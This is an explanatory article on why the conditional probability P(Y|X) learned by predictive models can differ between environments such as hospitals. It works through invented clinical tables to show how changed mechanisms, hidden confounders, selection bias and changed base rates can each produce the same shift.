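# Four ways the relationship P(Y|X) can shift: changed mechanisms, moving confounders, selection bias and changed base rates

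## What P(Y|X) is and what it means for it to shift

A predictive model takes measurements of a case, the inputs X, and estimates how likely some outcome Y is. A hospital might use one to estimate a patient's chance of sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, from their vital signs. The model is trained to estimate the conditional probability P(Y|X), read as "the probability of Y given X". This is the share of all cases with the same input values that have the outcome.

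That share always describes a particular population, such as the patients of one hospital over a few years, as recorded by one set of instruments. Researchers call such a setting an environment (also a domain, context or site). P(Y|X) shifts between two environments when at least one input value that occurs in both has a different probability of the outcome in each. A model that fits the first environment perfectly will then be wrong in the second, and more data from the first will not correct it.

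### Two factorisations, four kinds of shift

All the statistical information about X and Y together sits in their joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of every combination of values. Take 1,000 invented patients, with heart rate as the only input:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast heart rate | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Normal heart rate | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

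There are two routes to the 80 in the corner. Starting from the input, 260 patients in 1,000 have a fast heart rate, and about 31% of those have sepsis. Starting from the outcome, 100 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, and 80% of those have a fast heart rate. In symbols:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Both factorisations hold for any joint distribution, and neither is mathematically better. Setting them equal and dividing by P(X) gives Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X), which converts P(X|Y) into P(Y|X).

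The standard taxonomy of shifts comes from letting one factor change while the other holds still. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give each of the four results a medical example:

| Shift | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | A model trained on younger patients meets older ones |
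| Concept | P(Y\|X) | P(X) | A revised treatment protocol changes what the same patient features lead to |
| Label | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | A disease is commoner at one hospital, with the same symptoms |
| Anti-causal feature | P(X\|Y) | P(Y) | Different imaging equipment renders the same pathology differently |

The shifts in the table's two lower rows usually change P(Y|X) too, although only one other row lists it as what changes. Bayes' rule in its odds form shows why. The odds of sepsis given a fast heart rate are the base-rate odds (1 to 9 in the table) times the ratio P(fast|sepsis) / P(fast|no sepsis), which is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. If the base rate doubles to 20% and the ratio stays at 4, the base-rate odds become 1 to 4 and the probability of sepsis rises to 50%. Label shift therefore changes P(Y|X) at every input value, except those that occur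 only with the outcome or only without it. An anti-causal feature shift changes the ratio instead of the base-rate odds, and generally changes P(Y|X) as well.

Usage varies too. Butler and colleagues reserve "concept shift" for the pure case in which P(X) stays put, whereas Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, apply it to any difference in P(Y|X). The wider sense is the more useful one, since real shifts seldom leave P(X) alone. ("Conditional shift", confusingly, often means a change in P(X|Y).)

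Even with agreed names, people put the same event in different rows. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, a 2026 review, counts scanner differences as covariate shift, and so assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same when the scanner changes. Butler and colleagues put imaging equipment in the bottom row. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, treat it as a separate category, acquisition shift. "Covariate shift" is the right description only if every image still goes with the same probability of disease as before. If a new scanner renders healthy tissue as bright as the old one rendered a tumour, that probability has changed for the same image, and the description is wrong.

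So the taxonomy lists what might stay the same but gives no reason to expect that it will. In the MIT lecture slides *Dataset Shift*, Sontag describes doing well on a new distribution with data only from an old one as an impossible problem, because it is not well-posed without further assumptions or information about the new distribution.

### What a causal graph adds

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. Each variable has a mechanism, the process that sets its value from its direct causes, written as the variable's probability given those causes. This is useful if, as *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) assumes, a mechanism carries no information about the distribution of its causes. A change in one then gives no reason to expect a change in the other. The paper's example is the cell's machinery for splicing genetic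 sequences, which may work in much the same way across species whose sequences differ a good deal. This assumption about nature is plausible, but no theorem guarantees it.

Two shapes in these graphs matter for shifts, and the first is the common cause. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York. Age affects both how people respond to the treatment and how well they speak the language, so language skill predicts response without affecting it. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skill will tend to differ in age, and so in how they respond. Among people of the same age, the association between skill and response disappears. An unmeasured common cause of the inputs and the outcome is called a latent confounder.

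The other shape is the common effect, or collider, where conditioning has the opposite effect and creates an association that didn't exist before. If we toss two fair coins many times and keep only the tosses with at least one tail, a head on the first coin means the second must be tails, while a tail on the first leaves the second at fifty-fifty. Each coin now helps predict the other, although neither influences the other.

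Reddy and colleagues use the graph to show that the type of shift depends on where a hidden variable U sits. Suppose only the distribution of U differs between two environments. If U causes Y and Y causes X, then P(X|Y) stays the same, which is label shift. If U causes X and X causes Y, then P(Y|X) stays the same, which is covariate shift. If U causes both X and Y, then P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change. The joint distribution of X and Y at each value of U stays the same even in this last case, but U is unmeasured.

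The causal direction between X and Y matters for the same reason. Schölkopf and colleagues use the term causal prediction for predicting an outcome from its causes. Here P(Y|X) is itself a mechanism, and a change in the mix of inputs gives no reason to think it has changed. (They point out that a fitted model may still need adjusting, because with finite data it will fit best where the training inputs were dense.) Predicting a cause from its effects is anticausal prediction, which is very common. Handwriting recognition is an example, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, and the program infers the intention from the image. In that direction the mechanism is P(X|Y), and P(Y|X) depends on both the mechanism and the base rate, so it changes when either of them does. All this assumes that X and Y have no hidden common cause, as Schölkopf and colleagues state.

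Castro and colleagues test the causal direction between an image and its label by asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a mole would change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", so the image causes the label. The edit would not change a laboratory's finding on the tissue, and in that case the disease causes the mole's appearance. The same photographs can therefore pose a causal or an anticausal problem, depending on which label a team decides to predict. Some cases are harder to classify. A radiologist's report seems to follow from the scan, but the radiologist may also have read the patient's blood results.

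### Three causes, and a fourth

Butler and colleagues open their paper with an invented case. Researchers build a sepsis model that does well at their own hospital but is inaccurate at a second one. Investigators notice that the inputs have a different distribution there, which looks like covariate shift. They try the standard correction, importance weighting, which counts training cases more if their inputs are more common at the new site. Performance hardly improves. Then someone notices that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different data at each, and the solution is to calibrate the measurements.

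In the heart-rate table, suppose the second hospital's monitor reads a few beats high, so that a quarter of the patients with a normal rate, septic or not, are recorded as fast. With the same 1,000 patients, the fast row now holds 445 people, 85 of them septic, and the probability of sepsis given a fast reading drops from 31% to 19%. Importance weighting multiplies every fast case in the training data by 445/260, about 1.7, and every normal one by 0.75. This doesn't correct the error, because all the fast cases get the same weight and the share of sepsis among them stays at 31%. Subtracting the extra beats from the new readings restores the original table.

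From cases like this Butler and colleagues draw a general claim. A shift in P(Y|X) has three possible sources, they write: a change in the causal mechanism, a movement in the distribution of a latent confounder, and selection bias, "each producing the same statistical signature but requiring different solutions". The ingredients are older. Schölkopf and colleagues credit Amos Storkey's work of 2009 with describing both data sets that come from filtering on a common effect and data sets that correspond to different values of a common cause. The 2026 paper sets them side by side as rival explanations of one observation, in a single sentence and without working through an example. The claim is right, though: one pair of tables for X and Y can come from any of them. (Measurements of other variables may break the tie, as *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) works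 out for hidden causes and selection.)

That sentence leaves out changed base rates, which the paper covers separately as label shift, a change in P(Y). But when the outcome causes the inputs, a new base rate also shifts P(Y|X). In the heart-rate table, doubling the frequency of sepsis raised P(Y|X) from 31% to 50%, with the same equipment, no hidden common cause and no filtering of patients. In a graph where nothing causes Y, the mechanism of Y is P(Y), so a changed base rate is formally a changed mechanism. It still deserves its own category because the link between outcome and inputs, P(X|Y), is unchanged, and the new base rate is enough to correct the predictions.

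The four causes, then, are these:

- **Changed mechanism.** The process that produces or records a variable differs between environments, so that the same causes lead to different recorded values.
- **Moving confounder.** An unmeasured variable U influences both X and Y, and P(U) differs between environments while P(X|U) and P(Y|X,U) stay the same.
- **Selection bias.** Whether a case enters the data depends on its own values. P(Y|X) moves if, among cases with identical inputs, those with the outcome are more or less likely to get in; filtering on the inputs alone leaves it as it was.
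- **Changed base rate.** P(Y) differs between environments while P(X|Y) stays the same.

The four categories overlap slightly. Castro and colleagues observe that selection that depends only on the outcome has the same effect as a base-rate shift. For example, a study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people changes the frequency of the disease in the data without changing anything about the disease itself.

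### Two meanings of "selection"

Pearl and Bareinboim use selection diagrams, which are causal graphs with extra nodes labelled S. An arrow from an S node to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between two populations, and a missing arrow means the mechanism is assumed to be the same in both. The name can mislead readers, because the S nodes don't represent who was selected into the data. A footnote in their paper treats sampling selection bias as a separate, man-made problem.

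*Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, a 2019 survey, uses both kinds of S node and calls both kinds of graph "selection diagrams". In its example from labour economics, S equals one for women in the sample, which has wages only for those who chose to work. In its example from Indian schools, S marks a difference in family income between Vadodara and Mumbai. Readers can reliably tell the two kinds of node apart by their arrows, because a node that marks a difference between environments sends arrows out, while a node that marks inclusion in the data only receives them.

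Castro and colleagues use D for the environment and S for inclusion. Butler and colleagues draw their "shift variables" as squares, but their case studies use S for both. It stands for a clinic's prescribing policy in one about dementia and for hospital admission in another about heart failure.

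## One pair of tables, four explanations

Take a blood marker that is either high or normal (X = 1 or 0) and a disease that a patient either has or lacks (Y = 1 or 0). A team trains a model at one hospital and puts it to use at another. Out of every 1,000 patients, the two sets of records contain:

| | High marker, diseased | High marker, healthy | Normal marker, diseased | Normal marker, healthy |
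|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Deployment hospital | 160 | 160 | 40 | 640 |

At the training hospital, 400 of the 500 patients with a high marker have the disease, a risk of 0.80. At the deployment hospital, 160 of 320 do, a risk of 0.50. For patients with a normal marker, the risk falls from 0.20 to 0.059 (40 of 680). The model learned the training hospital's risks, so it overstates the risk for both groups at the deployment hospital.

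The numbers are invented, and each of the four causes of a P(Y|X) shift reproduces all eight of them exactly.

### Four ways to get the same eight numbers

Suppose a high marker damages the body and so causes the disease. The second hospital gives its patients a protective drug, which lowers the risk to 0.50 with a high marker and 0.059 with a normal one. High markers are also rarer there, at 32% of patients instead of 50%. Of 1,000 patients, 320 have a high marker, and 160 of them are diseased. The other 680 have a normal marker, and 40 of them are diseased. These are the counts in the deployment row, and they result from a changed mechanism plus a change in how common X is.

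Or suppose that a chronic infection, for which neither hospital tests, both raises the marker and brings on the disease. Per 1,000 patients of each kind:

| | High marker, diseased | High marker, healthy | Normal marker, diseased | Normal marker, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 520 | 70 | 130 | 280 |
| Not infected | 40 | 190 | 10 | 760 |

These two rows are the same at both hospitals. Only the share of infected patients differs, at 75% in the first and 25% in the second. The first cell of the training table is therefore 0.75 × 520 + 0.25 × 40 = 400, and the first cell of the deployment table is 0.25 × 520 + 0.75 × 40 = 160. The same method gives the correct values for the other six cells.

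This is the moving confounder. Matsuno (2025), in *Source Component Shift Adaptation via Offline Decomposition and Online Mixing Approach*, studies data that come from several fixed sources in changing proportions, such as goods from different factories. At any input value, the risk is the average of the sources' own risks, weighted by each source's share of the cases with that value. Here the sources are infected and uninfected patients. Among patients with a high marker, the risk is 0.88 for the infected (520 of 590) and 0.17 for the uninfected (40 of 230). The infected make up 88% of high-marker patients at the training hospital and 46% at the deployment hospital, so the average risk is 0.80 at the first and 0.50 at the second. Among patients with the same marker and infection status, the risk is the same at both hospitals.

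A third possibility is selection bias, where medicine works the same way in both places but the training records are incomplete. The training team drew on a population just like the second hospital's. Diseased patients were scarce, so the team kept all of them and only a quarter of the healthy ones. Sampling the deployment row this way leaves 160, 40, 40 and 160, or 400 records. Multiplying each count by 2.5 to bring the total to 1,000 gives the training row.

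Finally, the disease may release the marker. At both hospitals, the marker is high in 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones, so as a test it has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Only the base rate differs. Half of the patients at the first hospital have the disease, compared with a fifth at the second. Of 1,000 patients at the second hospital, 200 are diseased and 800 are healthy, and 160 in each group have a high marker.

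### Why it works for almost any pair of tables

The numbers were chosen so that the base-rate explanation would fit. The other three explanations would fit any numbers, as long as no cell is empty.

T is the training table and D is the deployment table, each written as shares that add up to 1. Because P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X), a changed mechanism can explain any T and D, as long as each hospital can have its own P(X) and its own P(Y|X).

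Selection can produce the training table if each deployment patient is kept with a probability proportional to T/D in that patient's cell. The number of records kept in each cell is then proportional to D × T/D = T. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so we divide by the largest ratio. In the example, T/D is 2.5, 0.625, 2.5 and 0.625, so the probabilities are 1, 0.25, 1 and 0.25, as in the filter described above.

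The selection argument also works in the other direction. Keeping every healthy patient and a quarter of the diseased ones from the training table yields the deployment table. Perhaps the second hospital sends most of its diseased patients to a specialist clinic before anyone records them. So even someone who is sure that selection is the cause still has to find out which records were filtered.

For the moving confounder, take a small positive number k and build two new tables by overshooting a little in each direction:

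A = T + k(T − D)

B = D + k(D − T)

The entries of T − D add up to zero, so A and B each add up to 1. Every cell of T and D is above zero, so for small enough k no entry of A or B is negative, and both are proper probability tables. A little algebra then gives

T = [(1 + k)A + kB] / (1 + 2k)

D = [kA + (1 + k)B] / (1 + 2k)

Both hospitals are therefore mixtures of the same two kinds of patient, in different proportions. Let U record which kind a patient is, and P(X|U) and P(Y|X,U) are the same everywhere while P(U) moves. With k = 0.5 the shares are 75% and 25%, and A and B are the infected and uninfected rows above. (If P(X) happens to be the same at both hospitals, this U affects Y only, and strictly it isn't a confounder. Splitting one of the two kinds of patient into two groups with different marker levels repairs that.)

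The infection is only one of infinitely many hidden variables that would fit the tables. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, found the full range of solutions to an equivalent problem. They were motivated by a detector that picks up neutrons and gamma rays together. Physicists cannot easily get a pure sample of either, so they have to recover the pure components from two impure samples. Many pairs of components fit, and the possible mixing proportions fill a four-sided region. At exactly one point in that region, neither component contains any of the other, and this is also where the two components differ most.

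In the marker example, the largest portion of the deployment table that could sit inside the training table is the smallest value of T/D, which is 0.625. The largest portion of the training table that could sit inside the deployment table is 0.4. The formulas of Blanchard and colleagues turn these into proportions: 0.625 × 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.5 of the training patients lack the hidden trait, and 0.4 × 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.2 of the deployment patients have it. So the trait falls from 50% to 20%. Everyone with the trait has the disease, and 80% of them have a high marker. Nobody without the trait has the disease, and 20% of them have a high marker. The hidden trait is therefore the disease itself, which makes the base-rate explanation the extreme case of the confounder explanation.

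### The one story that the tables can refute

A changed base rate is also the only one of the four explanations that data on X and Y alone could contradict. If only the base rate changed, the share of diseased patients with a high marker must be the same at both hospitals, and so must the share of healthy patients with one. The tables fit this explanation, because the marker is high in 80% of diseased patients at each hospital (400 of 500 and 160 of 200) and in 20% of healthy patients (100 of 500 and 160 of 800).

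Change the deployment row to 200, 200, 50 and 550 and the match is gone. The risk with a high marker is still 0.50, but now 27% of the healthy patients there have a high marker instead of 20%. No change in prevalence can do that. The other causes adapt without trouble. A filter that keeps all the diseased, 25% of the healthy with a high marker and 36% of the healthy with a normal one turns the new row into the training row, and k = 0.5 still yields two valid kinds of patient. (A filter that looks only at the outcome, like the one in the original story, would fail here too. Selection as a category survives because a filter may look at X and Y together.)

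In real samples, the shares will differ somewhat by chance, so the comparison needs a statistical test. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) provides one for outcomes that fall into categories. Within each outcome group, the method repeatedly shuffles the labels that record which environment each case came from. If P(X|Y) is the same in both environments, the real data should differ between them about as much as the shuffled data do. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, that is evidence against the base-rate explanation.

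Maia Polo and colleagues measure the size of each shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity that is zero only when two distributions are identical. It splits in two ways, just as the joint distribution does:

total shift = shift in P(X) + shift in P(Y|X) = shift in P(Y) + shift in P(X|Y)

For the marker tables, the total is 0.193. If we start from the marker, 0.066 of that belongs to P(X) and 0.126 to P(Y|X), with a little rounding. If we start from the disease, all 0.193 belongs to P(Y) and nothing to P(X|Y). The second split is much tidier, but that doesn't show that the base rate is the real cause, because the infection and the filter produce the same tables and therefore the same split. The test can only ever rule out the base-rate explanation.

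### A third hospital

All four explanations fit the data from both hospitals, so the second hospital can reasonably use 0.50 and 0.059 without knowing which explanation is true, as long as nothing else changes. The explanation starts to matter when a third hospital wants to use the model but has no outcome data yet and knows only that 41% of its patients have a high marker.

| Story | What the third hospital has in common with the others | Risk, high marker | Risk, normal marker | Diseased per 1,000 |
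|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed mechanism | The deployment hospital's rule | 0.50 | 0.059 | 240 |
| Changed mechanism | The training hospital's rule | 0.80 | 0.20 | 446 |
| Selection bias | The unfiltered P(Y\|X) | 0.50 | 0.059 | 240 |
| Moving confounder | The same two kinds of patient | 0.683 | 0.119 | 350 |
| Changed base rate | The same sensitivity and specificity | 0.683 | 0.119 | 350 |

Of 1,000 patients, 410 have a high marker, and 205, 280 or 328 of those have the disease, depending on which explanation is correct. A doctor who treats patients whose risk is above 60% would treat none of the 410 if 205 have the disease, and all of them if 280 or 328 do.

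The changed-mechanism rows depend on something that the tables do not contain, namely whether the third hospital uses the protective drug. If it has some other drug, even 0.50 and 0.80 are only guesses. Selection gives 0.50 because the training records were the misleading ones and the deployment hospital shows how the disease really behaves. (With the reverse filter, where the deployment records are the incomplete ones, the answer would be 0.80.)

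For the confounder, let u be the share of patients who are infected. High markers occur in 59% of the infected and 23% of the rest, so for 41% of all patients to have a high marker, 0.59u + 0.23(1 − u) = 0.41, which gives u = 0.5. Half of 520 plus half of 40 makes 280 diseased patients among the 410 with a high marker. For the base rate, let p be the prevalence of the disease. Solving 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.41 gives p = 35%, and 0.8 × 350 is again 280. The two explanations involve different processes in the patients' bodies but produce the same third table, with cells of 280, 130, 70 and 520.

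This happens because the infection line and the prevalence line are the same. As the share of one kind of patient rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along a straight line from one table to the other. Both lines pass through the training and deployment tables, and only one straight line passes through two points. The share of high markers changes steadily along this line, from 50% at the training table to 32% at the deployment table. The third hospital's 41% is exactly halfway, so its table is the average of the other two.

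That holds for every hidden variable with two values that fits the original tables, so we can predict the risk at the third hospital without knowing what U is. But if U has three or more values, the third table can lie off the line, and the risk need not be 0.683. The infection explanation also covers only part of the line. If 65% of patients at a hospital had a high marker, the infection would have to affect an impossible 117% of the hospital's patients. The base-rate explanation still works there, with a prevalence of 75% and a risk of 0.92.

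The agreement also holds only for the average risk. If an infection is at work, testing for it would split the high-marker patients, whose average risk is 0.683, into a group with a risk of 0.88 and a group with a risk of 0.17. A doctor could then treat the first group and not the second. If the disease simply releases the marker and nothing else is going on, there is no infection by which to divide the patients.

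Selection can produce the same figures in a different way. Suppose the third hospital has the same patients as the second, but its records include only 46% of the healthy ones. Then 41% of the records would also show a high marker. The formula gives a risk of 0.683 at a high marker, which is correct for the records, but the risk for the patients who walk in is 0.50.

Pearl and Bareinboim make a similar argument about their Los Angeles trial. If the only difference is that New Yorkers learn the language younger, the trial's average effect applies unchanged to New York. If the two cities have different age distributions, the effect may need reweighting. Without age records, the observed data fit both explanations. Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* makes the general point that many models are statistically equivalent while the environment stays the same, but stop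 being equivalent when something in it changes.

The third hospital might mix two of the explanations. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) studies shifts that combine a change of base rate with a change in P(X), and notes that knowing the new P(X) does not then determine the shift. At the deployment hospital in our example, the odds of disease are 1 to 1 with a high marker and 1 to 16 with a normal one. A new base rate multiplies both odds by the same positive number, and the share of high markers can then be changed to 41%. Every multiplier gives a valid third hospital, so the risk at a high marker can be anything between 0 and 1.

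One response is to look for a bound instead of a single number. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) aims to use the source data and a causal diagram to bound a quantity in the new environment, such as the worst error a classifier could make there. The bound is only as reliable as the diagram, which again has to come from outside the tables. The range from 0.50 to 0.80 in the table above is not such a bound, because it covers only five guesses, and a new mechanism at the third hospital could produce a value outside it.

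### When the two data sets do not overlap

The proofs assumed that every cell has someone in it. That is a mild assumption with four cells but a strong one with thirty vital signs, because many combinations will occur at one hospital and never at the other. Does the ambiguity go away when some cells are empty?

The data can rule out some versions of these explanations. If the deployment hospital has a kind of patient that the training hospital lacks, no filter on the training data will produce the deployment data, because a filter only removes patients. Tasche has to assume that one distribution includes every kind of case found in another before reweighting the first to match the second, and calls this a rather strong assumption. If each hospital has cases that the other lacks, neither hospital's data can be a filtered version of the other's.

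Selection remains a possible cause even then. Suppose a large population has the same proportions as an equal mix of the two data sets. Keeping each case with probability T/(T + D) gives the training data, and keeping it with probability D/(T + D) gives the deployment data. Both hospitals' data are then selected samples of one population, however many cells are empty.

The confounder also remains possible, but only in a rather trivial form. Blanchard and colleagues show that two bell curves with the same spread and different centres overlap everywhere, yet neither is a mixture that includes any of the other, because each becomes vanishingly thin relative to the other far enough out in one direction. If two hospitals' data looked like that, the only two-valued U that would fit is one that every patient at the first hospital has and nobody at the second does. Such a U hardly explains the difference,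 though it is possible, since an infection can be universal in one place and absent in another.

Non-overlap, where some input values occur at only one hospital, makes the base-rate explanation easier to refute. That explanation requires P(X|Y) to be the same at both hospitals, so it fails if diseased patients at one regularly show a marker level that diseased patients at the other never show. The other three explanations become harder to test, because at those input values there is no second risk to compare with the first, and each explanation is compatible with any value for the missing risk.

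### Choosing the simplest story

A more appealing reply is that we should believe the base-rate explanation because it changes one number, while the others require more changes. This argument has some merit, and we can test it by counting the changes each explanation requires.

A two-by-two table with a known total has three free numbers, so the pair has six. The changed-mechanism explanation uses six parameters (P(X) and two risks at each hospital). The confounder explanation uses eight (three for each of the two kinds of patient, and one for their mix at each hospital). That is two more than the data can determine, which is why the solutions of Blanchard and colleagues fill a region of the plane. The base-rate explanation fits all six numbers with only four parameters (sensitivity, specificity and two prevalences). If the true cause were an arbitrary changed mechanism, the match in P(X|Y)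 would be an odd coincidence.

But selection on the outcome also uses four numbers: three for the full population and one for the share of healthy patients who stay in the sample. It passes the same test, so simplicity doesn't favor either explanation, even though selection gives 0.50 at the third hospital and the base-rate explanation gives 0.683.

Other ways of counting favor other explanations. *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2024) assumes that mechanisms rarely change from one context to another. By that count, the changed-mechanism explanation does worst, because it needs changes in both P(X) and the rule, while the others each need only one change, in the infection rate, the filter or the prevalence. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* counts arrows in the causal graph. If X causes Y and both appear to shift, a hidden filter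 needs one arrow (from Y to the filter) and a hidden common cause needs two, so selection is the minimal explanation. A confounder could still produce the same pattern, as the paper notes, but it excludes that case because it isn't minimal.

I don't see how to rank these standards from the data, because each rests on an assumption about how hospitals differ. If two clinics in the same town use the same laboratory, it is sensible to assume that few things differ between them. But hospitals sometimes replace their equipment in the same year that the local population changes, and then the simplest explanation is wrong.

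### More variables and more environments

The proofs do not require X to be a single measurement. If each cell is a combination of fifty measurements and an outcome, the filter and the two kinds of patient can be constructed as before, given enough overlap. Adding measurements therefore does not by itself remove the ambiguity.

D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023), in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*, made four teaching data sets that show this for a related question, the effect of X on Y within a single environment. Each has a third measured variable, Z. In all four, a straight line fitted to Y against X has a slope of 1, and the correlation between X and Z is 0.7. Z is an effect of both X and Y in the first data set, a cause of both in the second, and a step on the way from X to Y in the third. In the fourth, two unmeasured variables cause Z, and one of them also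 causes X while the other also causes Y. The true effect of X on Y is 0.5 in the second data set and 1 in the others, and in the third all of it runs through Z. Adjusting for Z gives slopes of 0.55, 0.50, 0.00 and 0.88, respectively. Because the data alone don't show when to adjust, D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues suggest asking people who know the subject, or at least finding out which variable came first in time, since an effect cannot precede its cause.

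The same goes for the infection. If it fully explains the difference between the hospitals, then once both test for it, the risk with a high marker should be 0.88 for infected patients and 0.17 for the others at both places. If the risks still differ between hospitals among patients with the same infection status, the infection isn't the whole explanation. This test is possible only because somebody thought that this infection, out of everything one could measure, might matter.

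Data from more environments help, but less than one would hope. Suppose the third hospital collects outcomes and finds counts of 205, 205, 35 and 555. That table is off the line through the other two, which rules out a changed base rate and any hidden variable with two values, but it would fit either a changed mechanism or selection. Counts of 280, 130, 70 and 520 would instead suggest a changed base rate or a two-valued hidden variable, because they lie at the midpoint of the other two tables and a changed mechanism would produce them only by luck.

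However, the refuted causes can fit the data again if we give them more parts. If U has four values, one for each cell of the table, mixtures of the four kinds of patient can reproduce the tables of any number of hospitals. We can also give each hospital its own filter or its own rule. Fixing the number of kinds of patient in advance does not remove the difficulty. *A Mutual Contamination Analysis of Mixed Membership and Partial Label Models* (2016) shows that several observed mixtures have infinitely many non-trivial decompositions if two of them differ and one blends all the components. More environments help separate the causes when we also limit what may differ between environments, for example by assuming that few mechanisms change at a time and measuring enough variables to see which ones change together.

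## Changed mechanisms: when the process that produces the data is different

A structural causal model gives each variable V an equation, V := f(direct causes of V, noise). The noise stands for everything else that affects V and is independent of the noise in the other equations. V's mechanism differs between two environments if the function f or the distribution of the noise differs. This shows up in data only as a difference in P(V | direct causes of V) for at least some values of the causes. If only the frequencies of the causes' values differ, the mechanism is the same.

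The mechanism that changes need not be the outcome's own. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, classify shifts over time by which equation changed. They call a change in the outcome's equation target drift, and a change in the equation of any variable that has causes in the model endogenous drift. Either can change P(Y|X). But as long as the outcome's equation stays the same, so does the probability of the outcome given all of its direct causes, and a model with exactly those causes as its inputs would keep working.

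### Outcomes, definitions and measurements

The process that produces the outcome may change. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a patient who becomes resistant to a drug after long use. The recorded dose still means the same thing, but it now has less effect.

Sometimes the way patients are labelled changes even though the patients do not. In 2016, the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis replaced Sepsis-2 and moved the criteria from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs. A patient with an infection, a fever and a fast heart rate but healthy organs could count as septic under the old definition but not the new one. Butler and colleagues also mention COVID-19, which had no diagnosis code until April 2020. Before then, hospitals recorded cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A model trained on those records to predict pneumonia codes would predict too many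 of them in May, when patients with the same symptoms could be coded as having COVID-19.

The way an input is recorded can also change. Suppose a team trains a diabetes model on body mass index (BMI) measured by nurses, then uses it where people report their own. Of 1,000 hypothetical adults, 300 have a BMI of 30 or more and a 20% risk of diabetes, and the other 700 have a 5% risk. If a fifth of the heavier group report a BMI below 30, 760 people now have a recorded BMI below 30, and 12 + 35 = 47 of them develop diabetes. The risk in that group is therefore 6.2% instead of 5%, while the risk among people who report 30 or more is still 20%.

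A change in how doctors stage cancer can raise the survival rate in both the early and late stages even though the same people survive. Suppose 90 of 100 early-stage patients survive, and 30 of 100 late-stage patients. A more sensitive scan then finds that the tumour has already spread in 20 of the early-stage patients, 12 of whom will survive, so doctors move them to the late stage. Survival is now 78 of 80 (98%) in the early stage and 42 of 120 (35%) in the late stage, and 120 patients survive in total, as before. Doctors call this the Will Rogers phenomenon.

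### A prescription that changes its meaning

A model's input can also be somebody's decision. Butler and colleagues consider a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. Its inputs are whether the patient takes donepezil, a common drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease, and the level of p-tau217, a protein that indicates amyloid in the brain. In their causal graph, unmeasured neurodegeneration causes the prescription, the protein level and the later severity. Clinics differ only in their prescribing policy. A conservative clinic waits for advanced symptoms, while another prescribes at the first signs.

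The numbers in this example are invented because the paper gives none. Each clinic has 1,000 patients. Of these, 400 have advanced neurodegeneration and a 70% risk of severe dementia, and 600 have early neurodegeneration and a 10% risk. The conservative clinic prescribes donepezil to 75% of the advanced group and 5% of the early group. The other clinic prescribes it to 90% of the advanced group and 80% of the early group.

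| | Patients on donepezil | Severe in two years | Patients not on donepezil | Severe in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative clinic | 330 | 213 (65%) | 670 | 127 (19%) |
| Early-prescribing clinic | 840 | 300 (36%) | 160 | 40 (25%) |

Both clinics end up with 340 severe cases, and the disease takes the same course in each. But a model trained on the conservative clinic's prescriptions would predict about 570 severe cases at the other one. The hidden common cause has the same distribution at both clinics (40% of patients are advanced), but the mechanism that turns neurodegeneration into a prescription is different.

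By contrast, the protein has the same relationship to risk at both clinics, because clinic policy doesn't affect how the disease produces the protein. If the protein is high in 85% of patients with advanced disease and 15% of those with early disease, the risk at both clinics is 57% with a high level and 16% with a low level.

### Is a state's food-stamp rule a mechanism or a variable?

The definition is hard to apply when it is unclear which variables count as "direct causes". Food stamps, the US benefit that helps poor households buy food, are an example. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) includes the task of predicting who receives them, with a model trained on some regions of the country and tested on another. States run the programme, and income limits can vary a lot. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) reprints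 a California hearing decision that gives two limits for a person living alone in 2019–20, $1,354 a month or $2,082 under a looser category of eligibility.

Suppose state A used only the lower limit and state B only the higher one, and 80% of eligible people signed up in both. Someone who earns $1,700 a month would have no chance of receiving food stamps in A and an 80% chance in B. If income is the only cause in the model, the equation for receiving food stamps differs between the states, so the mechanism has changed.

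If we add a variable L for the income limit, the equation becomes "if income is at most L, the person receives food stamps with probability 0.8" in both states. Only the distribution of L differs. L is $1,354 for everybody in A and $2,082 for everybody in B. The changed mechanism has become a shifted variable, although nothing about the states themselves has changed.

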